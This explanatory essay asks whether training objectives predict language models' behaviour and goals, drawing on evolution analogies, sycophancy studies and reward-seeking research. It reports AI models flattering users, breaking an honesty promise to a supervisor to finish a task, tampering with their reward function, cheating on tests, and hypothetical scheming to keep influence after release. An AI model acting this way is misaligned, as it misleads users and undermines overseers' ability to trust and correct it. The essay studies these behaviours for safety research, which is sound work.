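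Anthropic's researchers found direct evidence of planning in 2025 when they examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". This shows that the model used the rhyme word to build the line, rather than merely representing words that might come up.

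Log loss can favor this kind of planning. A poet with a rhyme in mind chooses the rest of the line to lead up to it, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict the words before it more accurately. In the star puzzle, knowing the goal doesn't improve predictions after the first step, because the list of connections already determines each next point. Next-token training may therefore teach a model to look ahead when anticipating later words helps it predict earlier ones and no easier clue is available.

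This account came after both results, and the rhyme experiment doesn't test it. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, so its planning may not come from next-token prediction alone. Planning one line of verse is also much simpler than planning a novel. But one clear case refutes the claim that such models can't plan at all.

### What separates the hits from the misses

Absolute claims are easier to refute than relative ones. LeCun's formula implies that long answers will almost never be correct, so a single long, correct proof is strong evidence against it. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable answers are harder for models to get right.

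The TruthfulQA forecast also relied on a comparison, but it did not hold. The cipher experiments compared probable and improbable answers from the same model, which kept its knowledge and training fixed. Lin and colleagues compared small models with large ones, which differ in much more than how closely they imitate text. A larger model may repeat more misconceptions because it has learned more of them, or fewer because it has also learned the corrections. The objective does not determine which effect is stronger, and the balance can change as models grow.

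The compounding formula looks more exact than Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the shortcut, but it does not explain where errors come from or why a model couldn't correct them. Their account predicts which token the model will get wrong, what it will do after a wrong first step, and which changes to training should help. They could check each of these predictions separately.

Forecasters also need to consider the training data and any later training. Lin and colleagues did this in part, which is why their paper contains both a correct prediction and a wrong one. They reasoned that because models imitate human text, making them larger would not improve truthfulness much and changing the objective would improve it more. The prediction about size depended on how often text on the Internet repeats misconceptions relative to how often it corrects them, which they did not measure. The prediction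 about the objective depended much less on this, because developers can reward true answers whatever the pretraining text contains.

These lessons come from a few famous cases whose outcomes were already known, so they could themselves be after-the-fact explanations. Testing them would require a record of forecasts made in advance, including the forgettable ones. OpenAI did something similar before GPT-4 finished training, when it registered predictions of the model's success on programming problems. Most were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. But OpenAI extrapolated those predictions from the scores of smaller models, not from an argument about what the objective rewards. There appears to be no comparable record of predictions based on such arguments.

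## What a correct prediction says about a model's goals

A prediction based on the training objective can come true even if the model does not pursue that objective. Cotra predicted flattery because preference training rewards approval, but a chatbot that flatters people may not be seeking their approval. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded behavior, and many different goals, or none, can produce the same behavior.

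### Evolution and the taste for sugar

Biologists face the same problem with evolution. Natural selection favors traits that raise an organism's fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. This explains why people like sugar and fat, which gave their ancestors scarce and valuable calories. But people eat ice cream for the taste. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that anyone whose goal was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

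Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, call it a "seductive error" to treat maximizing fitness as the organism's own goal. The mistake is easy to make because evolution and goal-seeking both work by feedback, and because some parts of the mind do seek goals. They argue that behavior improves fitness today only to the extent that present conditions resemble those in which it evolved. A forecaster who assumes that people maximize fitness will therefore predict what they eat accurately where sugar is scarce but poorly in a supermarket, while one who assumes that they seek sweetness will predict it accurately in both places.

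Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste bud from its shape and its consequences. The cause is a long history of ancestors who ate sugar and had children. The shape is a sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food. The consequence today may be overeating, which can reduce fitness. For a language model, the cause is its history of training updates, and the training objective is part of that cause. The shape is the model's parameters, and the consequences include whatever it does with a new prompt.

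McCoy and colleagues compare their cipher results to the taste for fatty food. A tendency to favor probable text lowers log loss on ordinary pages but causes mistakes on ciphers. GPT-4 made such mistakes even after writing out every letter correctly, which looks more like that tendency operating where it doesn't help than an attempt to predict accurately.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor", which Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls a confusion of levels. Evolution shaped a celibate monk's brain, but the monk is not trying to reproduce. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude predicts where a line of text will break, it represents features such as the position in the line as points on a six-dimensional spiral, and compares them by rotating the spiral. Next-token training produced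 this method, but nobody could have guessed it from the formula for log loss.

### Whether models seek reward

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a similar argument about reinforcement learning. When an action earns reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not concern reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can. The robot was processing information about trash, so training strengthens its trash-related computations. The robot might later realize it could press the button itself. But doing so would only make it more likely to press buttons in future, which wouldn't help a robot that wants to put trash in cans.

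Training selects models that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this need not eventually produce models that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

The writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The dispute may be partly about scope. Turner's argument concerned policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model after it acts and are common in language model training. The argument applies less well to a system that chooses each action by calculating how much reward will follow.

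Some of the dispute is also about what the word "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* separates target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from success metrics, which measure how well it is doing. Reward is a success metric for the training process, but Turner denied that it usually becomes a target state for the trained model.

Turner's argument assumed that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. This assumption is weak for language models, because a language model is trained on text about reward and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner later acknowledged this and came to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a model that reliably puts the reward signal ahead of the task and tampers with that signal. In one Anthropic experiment that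 gradually nudged Claude toward such tampering, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

### Three explanations for a sycophantic answer

Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is B", and a model that would otherwise have answered A answers B. There are at least three explanations:

- The model seeks approval, and expects the user or a rater to like agreement.
- The model has a habit of agreeing, which a stated opinion triggers whatever the model expects to happen next.
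- The model treats the user's claim as evidence that B is correct.

They make different predictions in other situations:

| Situation | Seeks approval | Habit of agreeing | Treats claims as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User praises their own work but asks for blunt criticism | Finds more fault, even with good work | Still echoes the praise | Becomes blunter but reaches the same verdict |
| User passes on an unreliable stranger's claim | Ignores it, unless the user seems to believe it | Agrees, if anyone's opinion triggers the habit | Ignores it or moves away from it |
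| Model believes that nobody will rate the answer | Agrees less | Agrees as before | Agrees as before |

The prediction about blunt criticism depends on what the model has learned about people. Someone who asks for harsh comments will presumably be pleased to get them, so a model that seeks approval should supply them. But if people who asked for harsh comments usually rewarded praise during training, the same model should keep flattering. A useful test would include both good and bad work, to show whether the model criticizes because the user asked for it or because the work is bad. No published test appears to do this.

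*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a related test, in which a user took each side of a question in turn. On whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and with the other 95%. On the shape of the Earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. If the model has a habit of agreeing, firm knowledge can evidently override it. The result for cats and dogs is hard to explain as the model treating the user's opinion as evidence, because there is no fact about which animal is better.

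The prediction about the stranger follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a question has four options, and a model gives A a probability of 60% and B 20%, so the odds of B against A are 1 to 3. A stranger then claims that the answer is B. Assume that a stranger who is wrong picks one of the three wrong options at random.

| How often the source is right | Chance of saying B if B is right | Chance of saying B if A is right | New odds of B against A |
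|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3.3% | 9 to 1 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 1 to 9 |

The model should ignore a source who does no better than chance, and a source who is nearly always wrong should make it less confident in B.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that context influenced a model's answer more when the source seemed more reliable, as the evidence explanation predicts. The results from Yao and colleagues fit that explanation only in part. Their base models deferred less to the unreliable stranger than to the professor, but they still moved toward the answer the stranger suggested. A model that used the stranger's claim only as evidence would have moved away from that answer.

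*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) counts more strongly against the evidence explanation. Models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, and each model's rate differed by at most 4.4% between users who claimed to be beginners in the subject and those who claimed to be advanced students. This may not contradict the other results, since claims of expertise are weaker evidence than a record of being right or wrong.

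Another approach is to vary who holds the belief. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's judgment when nobody has expressed a view, when a third party has, and when the user has. The change from the first case to the second shows how far the model treats a belief as information. Any further change when the user holds the belief suggests deference to the user, if the two people are equally credible. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person claims produced more sycophancy than third-person ones.

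That extra deference could come from seeking approval or from a habit of agreeing with users in particular. To tell which, researchers need to vary whether the model expects approval.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in reinforcement learning. This method is better than telling the model in the prompt that nobody will rate its answer, because the model may disbelieve that statement or recognize the test.

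To change a model's beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted, researchers further trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewarded one thing and the leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks, and the difference between their results showed whose preference affected the model's behavior more. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

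The researchers used two opposing authorities because an earlier version with only one had failed. In that version, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. When the two authorities had opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks.

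They then tested saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
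| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents, as if it already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

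This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it thinks will earn reward. Turner's argument made that seem unlikely, but the result doesn't settle the dispute. Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without finishing its task over finishing its task without reward. In the promise experiment, one choice led to both reward and a finished task. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

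OpenAI's finished, released model gpt-oss-120b also favored the grader, with an average shift of 33 percentage points. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

Nobody seems to have used this method on sycophancy. In comments on an online summary of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers agreed it could work but said they had not explored other uses much. An experiment could give one copy of a chatbot documents in which raters reward agreement and users want correction, and another copy documents with those preferences swapped. If the chatbot agreed more when raters supposedly rewarded agreement, it would be seeking their approval. If it agreed more when users supposedly wanted agreement, it would be trying to please or serve them. If it followed neither preference, habit or evidence would better explain its agreement.

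The comments also quote Anthropic's test of a Claude model. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being graded mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders reward, and the researchers saw no large increase in bad behavior. Some of what the model had learned therefore depended on awareness of a grader, but its good conduct in general apparently did not.

### Different motivations that earn the same reward

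Why training leaves this question open is clearer from the framework that Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) present in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They divide a model into cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. For a coding agent rewarded for passing tests and pleasing a reward model, they describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum reward:

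- **Reward-seeking:** The agent values reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training.
- **Scheming:** The agent has some long-term goal and earns reward so that it will keep its influence after release.
- **A kludge:** The agent has many narrow drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, which together produce the best-rewarded behavior.

An approval-seeking chatbot would be close to a reward-seeker, while a habit of agreeing could be one part of a kludge. The motivation developers intend may earn less reward than any of these. For example, if some tests are faulty, an agent that writes correct code will score lower than one that does whatever passes them.

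Because reward doesn't distinguish among the three, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to other influences, which they call implicit priors. These favor different outcomes. A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow drives, but narrow drives need less reasoning and so work faster. A very large number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, which some people take as a reason to expect it. Habits from pretraining also persist, because a model never tries every behavior that would earn reward during reinforcement learning. The framework doesn't weight these influences, so it lists the possibilities without probabilities.

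Developers could test a model's goals by credibly offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even though the developers would then retrain it. A schemer, which seeks influence after release, should refuse so that it isn't found out. But a model with good intentions would also refuse, so the test can expose a reward-seeker more easily than a schemer.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, points out that the framework leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection on its motivations, and says this reflection might turn out to be their main cause. It also predicts that motivations will keep changing after release as models gain memory and exchange information with one another.

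### The charge of telling just-so stories

Critics of evolutionary explanations sometimes call them just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues treated nearly every trait as an adaptation and, when one adaptive story failed, looked for another. They compared some traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left between arches when a dome is built on top of them. These spaces are a by-product of the design, though artists have decorated them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them.

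Explanations based on training objectives are open to the same criticism. Researchers have attributed sycophancy to raters' preference for agreement, the politeness of human conversation, and the value of expert opinion. Each explanation starts from something that training rewards. Some sycophancy may also be a by-product, as in OLMo 3, which learned to back down by training on comparisons that nobody had judged.

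McCoy and colleagues cite Gould and Lewontin when they warn about teleological explanations. Their forecasts cover only a model's accuracy, not its internal computations, so the success of those forecasts doesn't support claims about the model's goals.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) says that most researchers who tried to teach language to apes failed to rule out the simpler possibility that the animals signed almost at random until they got what they wanted. Some sycophancy may also have a simpler explanation than a goal of pleasing the user. Models may favor whatever option they have just read, as they did when Yao and colleagues merely mentioned one.

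Tooby and Cosmides defend adaptive explanations, but they argue that a match between behavior and fitness itself needs explaining. The explanation has to identify the mechanism that produces the behavior and the past conditions that selected for that mechanism. For a sycophantic model, that would mean finding the internal mechanism that leads it to agree with users and the training examples that produced it.

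### Whether there is more to a goal than prediction

Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior in many situations by treating it as a rational agent. On this account, a chatbot wants approval if we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it does, and there is no separate fact about its real goal left to discover.

Mallen and Shlegeris use motivations similarly, as a way of modeling an AI's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. They don't claim that the AI contains any part shaped like a motivation or a belief. They acknowledge that their definition can fit any behavior, since one can always describe a model as seeking to do exactly what it did in each situation. Such a description predicts nothing about a new situation, so it would not meet Dennett's standard.

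Dennett's view requires predictions that hold across a wide range of situations, so one correct forecast isn't enough to attribute a goal. The assumption that people maximize their reproductive fitness fails this test because it wrongly predicts what they do when they have contraceptives or cheap ice cream. To pass, the assumption that a chatbot wants approval would have to correctly predict what the chatbot does when a user asks for criticism and when it believes that nobody will rate the answer.

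The two views differ when competing explanations predict the same behavior in every possible situation. Dennett would say that nothing is left to disagree about, while someone who thinks of a goal as part of a mechanism would keep examining the network. A schemer would behave differently from a reward-seeker after release, so on either view the two had different goals all along, even if nobody could tell them apart by their behavior in training.
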